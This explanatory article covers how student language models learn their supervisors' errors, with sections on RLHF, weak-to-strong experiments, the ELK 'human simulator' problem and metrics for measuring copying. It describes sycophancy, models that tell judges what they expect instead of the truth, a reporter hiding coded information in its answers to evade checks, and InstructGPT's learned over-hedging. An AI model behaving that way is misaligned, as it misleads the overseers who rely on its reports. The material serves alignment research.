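# When Strong AI Models Copy Their Supervisors' Mistakes

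## What does it mean for a model to copy its supervisor's mistakes?

Developers train large language models partly on example answers that people write and on people's choices of the better of two model answers. Training adjusts the model until its output fits these examples and choices. A second AI model can supply them instead. The person or model that supplies them is the *supervisor*, and the model being trained is the *student*. Supervisors are sometimes wrong, and a student can learn their mistakes. This matters most when the student is more capable than its supervisor, because it may then give a worse answer than it was able to give.

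Suppose a grader marks a model's answers to a hundred school science questions. She knows the subject well, but she wrongly believes that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun. (The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons.) Five of the questions depend on this point. A model that answers every question correctly gets 95 marks, while a model that predicts what the grader will accept gets 100. Both approaches earn the same marks on the other 95 questions, so the grader can't tell which one she is rewarding. If the model's score rises from 95 to 100 during training, she will think it has improved.

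The true answers to such questions are the *ground truth*. The grader's marks are *weak labels*, meaning answers or ratings from a supervisor that is sometimes wrong. Her mistake about the seasons is a *systematic error*, one that follows a pattern a student can learn. If she had instead misread five unrelated questions because she was tired, no rule would connect the mistakes, and a student could reproduce them only by memorising each one.

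In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI deliberately created both random and systematic errors. They took correct labels and corrupted the same number of them in several ways. In one version they flipped the labels of randomly chosen questions, and in another they flipped those of the longest questions. These two sets are equally accurate, but only the second contains a rule that a student can learn, which is that long questions get wrong labels. Systematic errors are seldom this simple in practice. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes weak models that rely on accidental features of their data, such as traces of a person's demographic group or of how the samples were collected.

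### Where a supervisor's beliefs enter training

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Developers then adapt it in a stage called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three methods, and a supervisor's beliefs enter each in a different way.

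Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct method. The developer shows the model a question *x* and a desired answer *y*, then changes the model's parameters to make *y* more probable. Training minimises −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is small when the model gives *y* a high probability. The supervisor writes *y*. If the grader writes the desired answers, her account of the seasons is the target, and the formula has no term for whether *y* is true.

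Training on human preferences takes a longer route. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the classic recipe, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors. For some 13,000 prompts the training data held written demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on those. For 33,000 prompts it held rankings, in which a contractor put between four and nine of the model's responses in order. From the rankings the team trained a *reward model*. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number, a score *r* for a given answer, in place of the next word. The scores have to fit the choices that people made, according to the rule

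P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

The reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. If raters choose the distance explanation of the seasons over the tilt explanation nine times in ten, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ln 9, or about 2.2 points, above the right one. The reward model is trained to predict which answer raters prefer, so with these scores it is working well. A model that scored the right answer higher would predict their choices less accurately.

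In the last stage the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this, with no human labels on any of them. A belief that came in through the comparisons now shapes answers to questions that no contractor judged. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the sequence in the same way: the reward model can absorb a bias in the raters' preferences, and optimisation against the reward model can then amplify it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure.)

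Lambert's remaining method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, came later and leaves less room for opinion. For example, a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code, and the result is the reward. The model cannot pick up a misconception about the seasons from this reward unless somebody writes the misconception into the check. But the method only works for tasks with checkable answers, so developers still depend on somebody's preferences for qualities that are hard to quantify.

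The "supervisor" is usually a group of people whose beliefs differ. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so the researchers' own views also shaped the data. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To save money, the team had most comparisons judged only once, which makes it hard to tell whether a rater's mistake was a habit or a slip. The team also divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. These models predicted the choices of the new raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. This suggests that most of what a reward model learns is common to the raters, which limits the influence of one rater's eccentric views but doesn't protect against a misconception that most people share.

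A supervisor's beliefs can affect its judgments even when those beliefs aren't about the subject of the question. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that raters' beliefs about a system's capabilities significantly change the preferences they give.

*Sycophancy* is a related term for fitting answers to what a user or rater believes or wants to hear, at the cost of accuracy. Much of the research concerns users. For example, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. In that case, the model can read the belief in the prompt. The grader's belief about the seasons, however, appears in none of her questions, so a student model has to infer it from her marks or from what it already knows about common misconceptions. The two cases overlap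 in training whenever raters give better marks to answers that agree with them.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The grader's problem is easy to fix by looking up the seasons, but supervision is harder when there is nowhere to look up the answer. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, and so could not reliably reward the right thing. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same concern, that weak supervisors may fail to give reliable labels, preferences or final judgements on complex outputs.

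One response is *scalable oversight*, methods that help a supervisor judge work it could not judge well unaided, for instance by having a second model criticise the first one's output. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for the whole research area of aligning models smarter than humans. Scalable oversight in the narrower sense improves the labels, whereas Burns and colleagues studied what a capable student learns when the labels stay flawed.

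Nobody can directly measure whether a student model copies its supervisor's mistakes on superhuman tasks, because counting the student's errors requires the true answers, which nobody has. A *weak-to-strong experiment* instead uses a small model in place of the human supervisor, a large model in place of the superhuman student, and a task whose answers the experimenters already have. It runs as follows.

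1. Split the training questions in half, keeping related questions together. Fine-tune the small model on one half, using the true answers. It becomes a fairly good but fallible supervisor.
2. Have the small model answer the other half. Its answers are the weak labels. They can be probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a statement is correct.
3. Fine-tune the large model on those weak labels. It never sees the true answers.
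4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true answers. The score that this copy reaches is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its labels.
5. Score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against the ground truth on test questions that none of them has seen.

The split in the first step matters because a model that labelled its own training questions could repeat memorised answers, and its labels would make it look more capable than it is.

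Suppose the small model scores 60% and the strong ceiling is 90%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, while one that wasn't misled by any of the errors in the labels would reach 90%. Most actual students score somewhere in between, and researchers call the share of the gap they close the performance gap recovered, or PGR. As the research group EleutherAI points out in its replication with open models, perfect imitation of the supervisor would give a PGR of zero.

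Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They used 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions (such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct), as well as chess puzzles and the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The "ground truth" for those comparisons is human preferences, so that test can show whether a student inherits the small model's errors in predicting people's preferences, but not whether the people were right.

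Later teams have kept this design but used different models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's 2026 study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. They wanted a substantial gap between the two, a supervisor that did better than chance, and models small enough to fine-tune in under two hours. They again trained the supervisor and student on separate data. The tasks were to pick the better of two chat replies and to judge whether a mathematical solution or a piece of code was correct. For each task, the team also kept an extra test set that was harder or came from a different source.

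Training a student for too long can make it worse, so researchers often stop when its score on a separate validation set stops improving. EleutherAI labelled that validation set with the weak supervisor's predictions. Using true answers to choose the stopping point would have made the experiment unfair, because the student would benefit from knowledge that a real supervisor in this position does not have. Burns and colleagues tried this for comparison and called it cheating.

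Using a small model as the supervisor makes experiments quick and cheap to repeat on almost any task, but it is an imperfect substitute for a person. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the results may look better than they should. First, large models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so future models will probably predict easily what a human would say. The models in the experiment had no comparable exposure to a small model's habits, which may be partly why they failed to copy it. Second, the training text of today's models contains many correct human answers to tasks like these, so the student may already have seen the right answer. That will not be true for knowledge that no human has. The team suggested checking the analogy by having people with limited knowledge, such as third-grade pupils, supervise a strong model.

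### Three sources of a wrong answer

A model copies its supervisor's mistake when training on the supervisor's marks teaches it a wrong answer in place of the correct one it would otherwise have given. Suppose a grader believes that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, and a model trained on her marks gives the same explanation. The model may have learned the error from her marks, but it may also have guessed because it never learned the correct explanation, or picked up this common misconception from the text it was first trained on. What follows concerns only errors learned from the supervisor. These errors also need a different remedy from ignorance. More study may correct ignorance, but more marks from the same grader won't correct copying, because every mark she gives on the seasons repeats the error.

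Ouyang and colleagues listed three simple mistakes that InstructGPT still made, and they fit the distinction fairly well. The model did worse when an instruction contained several constraints, which looks like a limit of ability. It also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The team suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to handle them, which would make this the model's own error. Finally, the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The team suspected that this came partly from its instructions to contractors, which told them to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward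 model may have learned to do the same. These explanations are only suspicions, but if the last one is right, the hedging is an example of a copied error in a working product.

The weak-to-strong design helps distinguish copying from ignorance. If the ceiling model, which learned from true answers, also gets a question wrong, ignorance is the more likely explanation. If the ceiling model gets it right and the student repeats the supervisor's wrong answer, the student probably copied it. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the student may have reached it independently. The student's confidence doesn't settle the matter either. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* that a strong model can become confidently wrong on exactly the examples in its weak teacher's blind spots.

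A student can copy its grader's mistakes without meaning to deceive anyone. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, reporting what one believes, from truthfulness, reporting what is true. A student that has adopted the grader's false belief is honest but not truthful. Another student might still represent the tilt explanation internally but give the distance explanation because it earns marks. Researchers call a model that answers by predicting a human judge's conclusion a human simulator. Even this student need not be following a plan, because training raises the probability of whatever scored well, including the wrong explanation.

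*Epistemic Traps* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about sycophancy with a formal model. An agent receives only "preferred" or "not preferred" as feedback, and its picture of human preferences is too simple to capture what people value. If the feedback favours agreement over correctness, the agent predictably becomes sycophantic without any malfunction. Burns and colleagues assume in their plan for aligning superhuman models that base models have no long-term goals and are not deceptive, but they still count imitation of the supervisor among the main ways the plan could fail.

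## Why would training favour the supervisor's answer over the true one?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known account of why training can favour imitating the supervisor. The paper is about how to train a model to report facts that it has worked out but its human judges can't see. Researchers call this problem ELK.

### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the camera's recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge from the predicted footage whether the diamond seems safe, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve. Some of those actions stop a thief, while others let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper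 with the camera, which produces footage that looks just as good. But to correctly predict reassuring footage after a theft, the predictor must have computed somewhere that the footage is false.

The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. They would hope that the reporter will keep answering correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

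Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. For simplicity, they assume the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's location and picks the description that fits. The *human simulator* calculates what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted footage and the actions, and ignores most of what the predictor has inferred.

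The training labels are the answers people give. The simulator outputs the answer a person would give, while the translator outputs the answer that follows from the predictor's own variables. When people judge correctly, these answers are the same and both reporters fit the labels perfectly. Only the simulator fits when people are wrong and the predictor is right. An accurate simulator therefore never does worse than the translator on the training data, and it does better if the labels contain any such mistakes.

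That advantage can be large. Under the −log *p* loss of supervised fine-tuning, a translator that assigns 99% probability to its answers has a loss of about 0.01 when the label agrees with it and 4.6 when the label is wrong, so one wrong label adds as much loss as about 460 correct ones. The translator could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence in every answer, but learning when people make mistakes would reduce it further.

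Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, made much the same argument about teaching an AI to recognise strawberries. One person places objects on a pedestal, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry. The label depends on the object and on her eyesight, judgement and finger. "Whatever makes her press the button" therefore fits the labels better than "strawberry" does, and it includes any plastic strawberry that fools her. Yudkowsky added that the problem may appear only once a model is capable enough to represent the labeller's psychology. If so, good behaviour in a weaker model is weak evidence that a stronger one trained the same way will behave well.

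Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on the case where the labels contain no mistakes. They thought developers could probably reduce or tolerate labelling errors, whereas nobody knew how to make training produce the translator even with perfect labels. With perfect labels, which reporter training produces depends on which is easier to learn. Mistakes in the labels add a direct incentive to learn the simulator.

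### Unlimited data and a flexible student

The same argument applies to any student that learns from weak labels, with or without a separate predictor. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the supervisor gives answer *y* to question *x*, and *q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the student gives it. With unlimited labels, the student's average loss is

average over *x* of [H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)].

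The entropy, H(*p*), measures how unpredictable the supervisor's answers are and doesn't depend on the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*), measures the mismatch between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the supervisor on every kind of question in the training data. A student flexible enough to represent the supervisor will reproduce it if training continues until the loss can fall no further.

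One reply is that a student can't learn random errors, and the formula supports this. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and makes random errors on the rest. The best-fitting student gives the true answer a probability of 70% on every question. If it always states the likelier answer, it will be right every time, but if it picks answers at random according to those probabilities, it will be wrong as often as the supervisor. Choosing the likelier answer doesn't remove systematic errors. If a supervisor reliably says that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, the best-fitting student gives that answer nearly all the probability.

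Whether an error is random also depends on what the student can observe. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the labeller slips on a banana peel and marks a scarf as a strawberry. A model that sees only the pedestal can't predict this, but one that also sees the control-room floor could learn that labels go wrong when there is a banana peel on it. A more capable or better-informed student may find patterns in mistakes that would look like noise to a weaker one.

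### A Bayesian student

Real training uses limited data, so it matters how quickly the evidence for imitation builds up. Consider an idealised student that uses Bayes' rule to weigh two explanations of its labels. One is that the labels are the true answers, with random errors 5% of the time. The other is that they are the supervisor's beliefs, with the same error rate. When the supervisor's belief is correct, both explanations predict her label equally well, so the odds between them stay the same. When she states a misconception, her label had a 5% chance under the truth explanation and a 95% chance under the supervisor explanation, so the odds shift towards the supervisor explanation by a factor of 19. A student that started out a million to one in favour of the truth explanation would favour the supervisor explanation after five such labels, since 19<sup>5</sup> is about 2.5 million.

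This calculation assumes that the student has a theory that describes the supervisor's labels, which a more capable student won't necessarily have. Suppose a supervisor is undecided about whether a coin always lands heads or always lands tails. If it chooses between these two theories afresh for each label, its labels will be a mix of heads and tails. A student that knows only the same two theories can't explain the mix, because neither theory allows both outcomes. To imitate the supervisor, it needs a third theory, in which each flip can go either way. A student can therefore know every theory the supervisor knows and still be unable to predict its labels. Similarly, emulating an old games console in software takes a much more powerful machine than the original console.

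This suggests one reason why students can outperform their supervisors, as Burns and colleagues found they often do. Someone who could only conceive of grammatical sentences couldn't predict the misprints in a textbook, so they would learn roughly what the corrected book says. A student model's limitations help it in the same way, by ruling out the supervisor's mistakes and leaving the truth as the best available fit. Theorists have made this precise for particular kinds of student and error. If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink as students become capable enough to model the mistakes. With a big enough gap between student and supervisor, and enough labels, the student should imitate those mistakes again.

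### Is the truth easier to learn?

A student might still learn the truth if the truth is the simpler pattern, because a preference for simplicity can outweigh a limited number of mistaken labels. If a description of the supervisor's beliefs takes 1,000 more bits than a description of the truth, a Bayesian student that favours short descriptions starts with odds of 2<sup>1000</sup> to one for the truth. If each mistaken label then shifts the odds towards the supervisor's beliefs by a factor of 19, about 236 of them would cancel this advantage.

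Christiano and colleagues call this limit a margin of error. If 10,000 examples were enough to teach the direct translator, they reason, training could tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. Human labels are rarely that accurate. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT often disagreed, although much of that disagreement may reflect taste or random mistakes, which do less harm. Christiano and colleagues propose to widen the margin by penalising an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, by having an AI critic point out where the person may have erred, and by rechecking the few labels that influence the reporter most.

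Answering truthfully may be simpler than simulating a person, because the human simulator must contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the translator needs only a definition for each of the person's concepts. A penalty on complexity might then be enough to select the translator. But the person's model of the world has a fixed size, while the predictor's can keep growing. The more the two models differ, the longer the translation becomes.

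The report gives an example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The imaginary humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain what they see as objects with familiar behaviours, such as drifting diagonally. To translate between the two, a reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and a pattern twice as large needs a description twice as long. The description of the humans' rules of thumb grows more slowly, so for large enough objects, the humans' reasoning takes less to describe than the objects themselves. The example is artificial, but it shows that a preference for simplicity doesn't always favour the truth.

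Pretraining on human writing also makes it easier for a model to imitate people. Christiano and colleagues thought a reporter trained jointly with its predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour. Burns and colleagues use the term *imitation saliency* for how easily a student can represent its supervisor's behaviour.

Pretraining can also favour the true answer. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some idea of whether that code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only have to draw out an ability the student already has. This is probably the strongest reply for today's models, because a short period of fine-tuning may be enough to draw out an existing ability but too short to teach a supervisor's peculiarities. It is less convincing for errors that are common in human writing. A model trained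 on internet text has seen the correct explanation of the seasons many times, but it has also seen the wrong one, along with articles about how many people believe it. Labels from a person with that misconception point to an explanation the model has learned just as well as the true one.

Limited data also offers some protection, but less when a reward model replaces the raters, because the language model can then encounter a misconception far more often than the raters expressed it.

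### Could a penalty rule out the human simulator?

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, developers could add a term to the loss that penalises the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues examined such ideas on paper, as a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes any possible situation in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center, where they developed the problem, then opened the game to the public. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*. Its researchers could name a counterexample to most of the proposals.

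One group of proposals began with two situations that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answers for both, while the direct translator can tell them apart. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state just to choose at random among the many stories a person would find consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary without showing what happened to the diamond.

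Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding only useful variation. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could pass on information in code, for example through its choice of words. Restricting the answers to a few fixed options and checking them for consistency makes this harder, but the reporter could still hide the code in its answers to questions that nobody can check from the footage, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could leave out questions so plainly unrelated to the vault, but the footage can also fail to show whether someone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could then hide the code in its answer to that question.

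Another proposal resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model trained to be honest while it is simple will stay honest as it grows. Developers would train a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise large changes from one reporter to the next. For the simplest predictor, translation may well be the easiest way to answer. After that, updating the translator should require a smaller change than switching to simulating people. The Alignment Research Center objected that predictors may not improve gradually. A predictor for the Game of Life might start by tracking whole objects and later begin to track cells as well. Its reporter would then need a new translator for the cells, and adding a human simulator could be a smaller change. The reporter would probably end up translating some of the predictor's knowledge and simulating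 a human for the rest.

*ELK Proposal* tries to make honest translation useful to the predictor itself. Halfway through its reasoning, the AI must hand its work to a simulated human mind, let that mind continue for a while, and then take the result back. If the AI filled the simulated mind with false beliefs, it would waste the thinking time and predict the footage less well. The proposal also includes a counterexample, suggested by the researcher Evan Hubinger, in which the AI shows the simulated human some footage from extra cameras that don't exist. This footage would be accurate and useful in training, but in a harder case the tampering might fool the imaginary cameras too, and the simulated human would never learn that the diamond had gone. *ELK Proposal* gives a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

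These counterexamples don't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. Under the rules of the game, a method fails if it goes wrong in any conceivable situation, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that works for today's models might stop working soon after models surpass people. They allowed that the simplest approach, training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones, might work in practice. They reported that Christiano gave about even odds that a solution exists for the worst case. The counterexamples do show that a reporter's good answers on checkable questions can't by themselves prove that it would be honest on the others.

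### A reporter that reasons for itself

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* disputes the usual diagnosis, arguing that the name "human simulator" is misleading because it suggests a reporter that aims to look good to people. The reporter may instead have learned to work out answers from the footage, roughly as a person would, without using what the predictor has worked out about the diamond.

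The argument starts from a model trained on questions and correct human answers, with no predictor involved. "Work out the answer" seems a simpler rule for it to learn than "predict what a human would think", which takes the same reasoning plus another step. The model will still fail on questions too hard for people, but only because its training never taught it how to answer them, so an incentive to be honest wouldn't help. The reporter needs a structure that uses the predictor's greater knowledge, and training may not find that structure if the predictor's concepts are hard to translate.

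This account is plausible when the labels are perfect. It fits a language model less neatly, because the same network holds the knowledge and gives the answer. The equivalent failure would be an answer that doesn't use something the network represents internally, the kind of knowledge researchers look for when they probe a model's internal states. The essay also accepts that the more human biases show up in the labels, the more likely a model is to learn to predict people, so it disagrees least with Christiano and colleagues where a supervisor makes systematic errors.

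The two diagnoses predict different behaviour when the supervisor is wrong but the evidence for the right answer is visible. A student that reasons for itself can answer correctly, while one that predicts the supervisor will repeat her mistake. If the evidence is hidden, so that only the predictor's knowledge could reveal the answer, both students are likely to fail, and a wrong answer can't show which one a developer has trained.

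## How can copying be measured?

A student's score doesn't show how much it has copied. A student gains points by correcting its supervisor's errors and loses points by missing questions the supervisor got right, and very different mixes of gains and losses can produce the same score. Suppose a small supervisor model and two students answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The supervisor gets 700 right. The strong ceiling is 900, the number the large model gets right after training on true answers. The students' results break down as follows.

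| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, student right | 660 | 580 |
| Supervisor right, student wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Supervisor wrong, student right | 120 | 200 |
| Supervisor wrong, student wrong | 180 | 100 |
| Student's total right | 780 | 780 |

Both students score 78%, but A shares 180 of the supervisor's 300 errors while B shares only 100.

### Performance gap recovered

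The usual headline figure in weak-to-strong experiments is

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score).

Both students have a PGR of (78 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.4. PGR depends only on the net gain of 80 questions, so it can't distinguish A from B. Even a PGR of zero doesn't prove copying, because a student that corrected all 300 of the supervisor's errors but got 300 other questions wrong would also have a PGR of zero.

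PGR also becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's score. If the ceiling were 72%, only two points above the supervisor, one extra point on the student's score would raise PGR by 0.5. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that PGR is not meaningful when the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling model.

Another weakness of PGR is that it compares the student with its supervisor, not with what the student could have done without the weak labels. If the large model would have scored 85% without fine-tuning, the weak labels lowered its score by 7 points, to 78%, yet its PGR is still positive. Some of the chess models that Burns and colleagues trained did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. For developers who have a few true labels, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a comparison that divides the error of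 a strong model trained on those labels by the error of the weakly supervised student. If the model trained on true labels scored 82%, the ratio would be 18/22, or about 0.8 (assuming that a perfect score is possible). A ratio below 1 means the developer would do better without the weak labels.

### Agreement with the supervisor

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. It is 84% for A and 68% for B.

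Burns and colleagues compare student-supervisor agreement with the supervisor's accuracy. A student that shared none of the supervisor's errors could agree with it on at most the 700 questions the supervisor gets right, so agreement above 70% means they share some errors. A's 84% agreement means it shares at least 140. Agreement below 70% doesn't rule out shared errors, since B agrees with its supervisor 68% of the time and still shares 100. They also compare agreement with the student's own accuracy. A matches the supervisor's answers more often than the true ones (84% versus 78%), while B matches the true answers more often. B has therefore learned the intended task better than it has learned the labels, even though it was trained only to fit the labels.

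Agreement on supervisor errors is a more direct measure, because it counts only the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. A repeats 180 of 300 errors, or 60%, and B repeats 100, or 33%. This measure ignores questions that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong, so B looks better than A even though B makes three times as many new mistakes. It also uses fewer questions, which makes it noisier. With 300 supervisor errors, A's 60% has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. A supervisor that was right 95% of the time would make only 50 errors on this test, and the margin would grow to about ±14 points.

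Multiple-choice questions allow a finer test than yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. With four options, a student that picked a wrong answer at random would match the supervisor's wrong answer a third of the time, so a much higher rate suggests that the errors have a common cause.

### Correcting for chance

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who answer independently and are each right 95% of the time. They would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of questions.

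Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a correction for this. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people, since two systems can reach the same accuracy by very different strategies. They first calculate how often two independent answerers with accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> would both be right or both be wrong:

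expected agreement = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>).

The corrected measure, known as error consistency or Cohen's kappa (κ), is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

κ is 1 when the student and supervisor err on the same questions, 0 when their errors overlap as much as independent answerers' would, and negative when they overlap less. For both students, expected agreement is 0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30 = 0.612. A's κ is (0.84 − 0.612) / 0.388 = 0.59, and B's is (0.68 − 0.612) / 0.388 = 0.18.

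Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ by imagining an answerer that copies another's result, right or wrong, on a certain share of questions and answers the rest independently. κ equals the share copied if the two are equally accurate, and needs an adjustment otherwise. In this example the adjusted shares are 54% for A and 16% for B. Subtracting a student's accuracy on the questions its supervisor gets wrong from its accuracy on those the supervisor gets right gives the same numbers. For A, this is 94% minus 40%, or 54 points. These shares describe the pattern of errors and don't establish that the student learned any of the errors from the labels.

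Differences in accuracy also limit how high κ can go. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives an upper limit of (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²) when two accuracies differ by *d*. The limit is 0.84 for the 8-point difference between the supervisor and these students, and 0.62 for the 20-point difference between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that gets everything right has a κ of 0 with any supervisor that makes mistakes. So κ tends to fall as students improve, and a falling κ is weak evidence that better students copy less of what they could have copied. κ works best for students with similar scores, such as A and B, and it needs a long test. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 questions the 95% confidence interval could span about 0.2.

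On multiple-choice questions κ has another gap, because it records only whether each answer is right. Two models that choose different wrong options count as agreeing. (Researchers have since adapted the measure to language models, in a variant called CAPA.)

A larger problem is that the formula for expected agreement treats every question as equally hard. Suppose two unrelated models both get the easy half of a test right, and on the hard half each is right half the time, independently. Each scores 75%. They agree on all the easy questions and half the hard ones, or 75% of the test, whereas the formula predicts 62.5%. Their κ is therefore 0.33, even though neither model copied the other.

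### A control student trained on the truth

Language models share many errors even when none has supervised another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantial, and it was higher for more accurate models and for models with features in common. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An attractive wrong option or a misconception in the training text can produce this agreement without any weak labels.

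To measure copying, experimenters need a control student that differs only in the labels it learned from. Weak-to-strong experiments already include one, the ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels. Experimenters only have to count how many of the supervisor's errors the ceiling model shares.

Suppose the control also gets wrong 60 (20%) of the 300 questions the supervisor got wrong. Only the excess above 20% can then be attributed to the labels. A's excess is 40 percentage points (120 questions), and B's is 13 points (40 questions). The ratio of A's copying to B's is therefore three to one, whereas without the control it would seem to be just under two to one.

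It helps to compare the models question by question as well as in total, because the errors that A shares with its supervisor may not include all 60 that the control makes. The shared errors that the control doesn't make are the clearest candidates for copying.

Even when the student misses a question that the control gets right, it may not have copied the supervisor's error. The control may have learned something from the true labels that the student never learned. Training a second student on labels with just as many errors, but placed at random, can help distinguish the two cases. If the second student misses the same questions, the first probably learned too little from its labels. If it gets them right, the pattern in the supervisor's errors is a better explanation.

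### Scores that fall during training

Copying may build up as training goes on. An experimenter can test the student against the ground truth at regular intervals and subtract its final score from its best one. If A peaked at 83% partway through and finished at 78%, the difference is 5 points, and A's PGR fell from 0.65 to 0.4.

A drop like this usually suggests that a model has begun to memorise individual training examples. Burns and colleagues point out that a student can also overfit by learning the pattern of its supervisor's errors. They saw scores fall before the student had finished its first pass through the training data. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for a drop that early, because the student had not yet trained on any example twice.

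The gap does not measure copying that happens from the start. A student that picked up the supervisor's errors in its first few hundred examples, and never improved on that, would show no drop. The gap can also be too large, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. A fall in accuracy may also have other causes, such as the loss of earlier knowledge. If copying is responsible, the student should agree with more of the supervisor's errors as its accuracy falls, and the control trained on true answers should not decline in the same way.

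A developer who stops training when the student best predicts held-out weak labels may recover only part of this gap. If A scored 80% under that rule, the developer would recover 2 of the 5 lost points.

### Adding an opinion to the prompt

The measures described so far all concern beliefs that a student learns from labels. To test whether a model changes its answers to match a belief stated in the prompt, a researcher can ask a question neutrally, ask it again with an opinion attached, and compare the answers.

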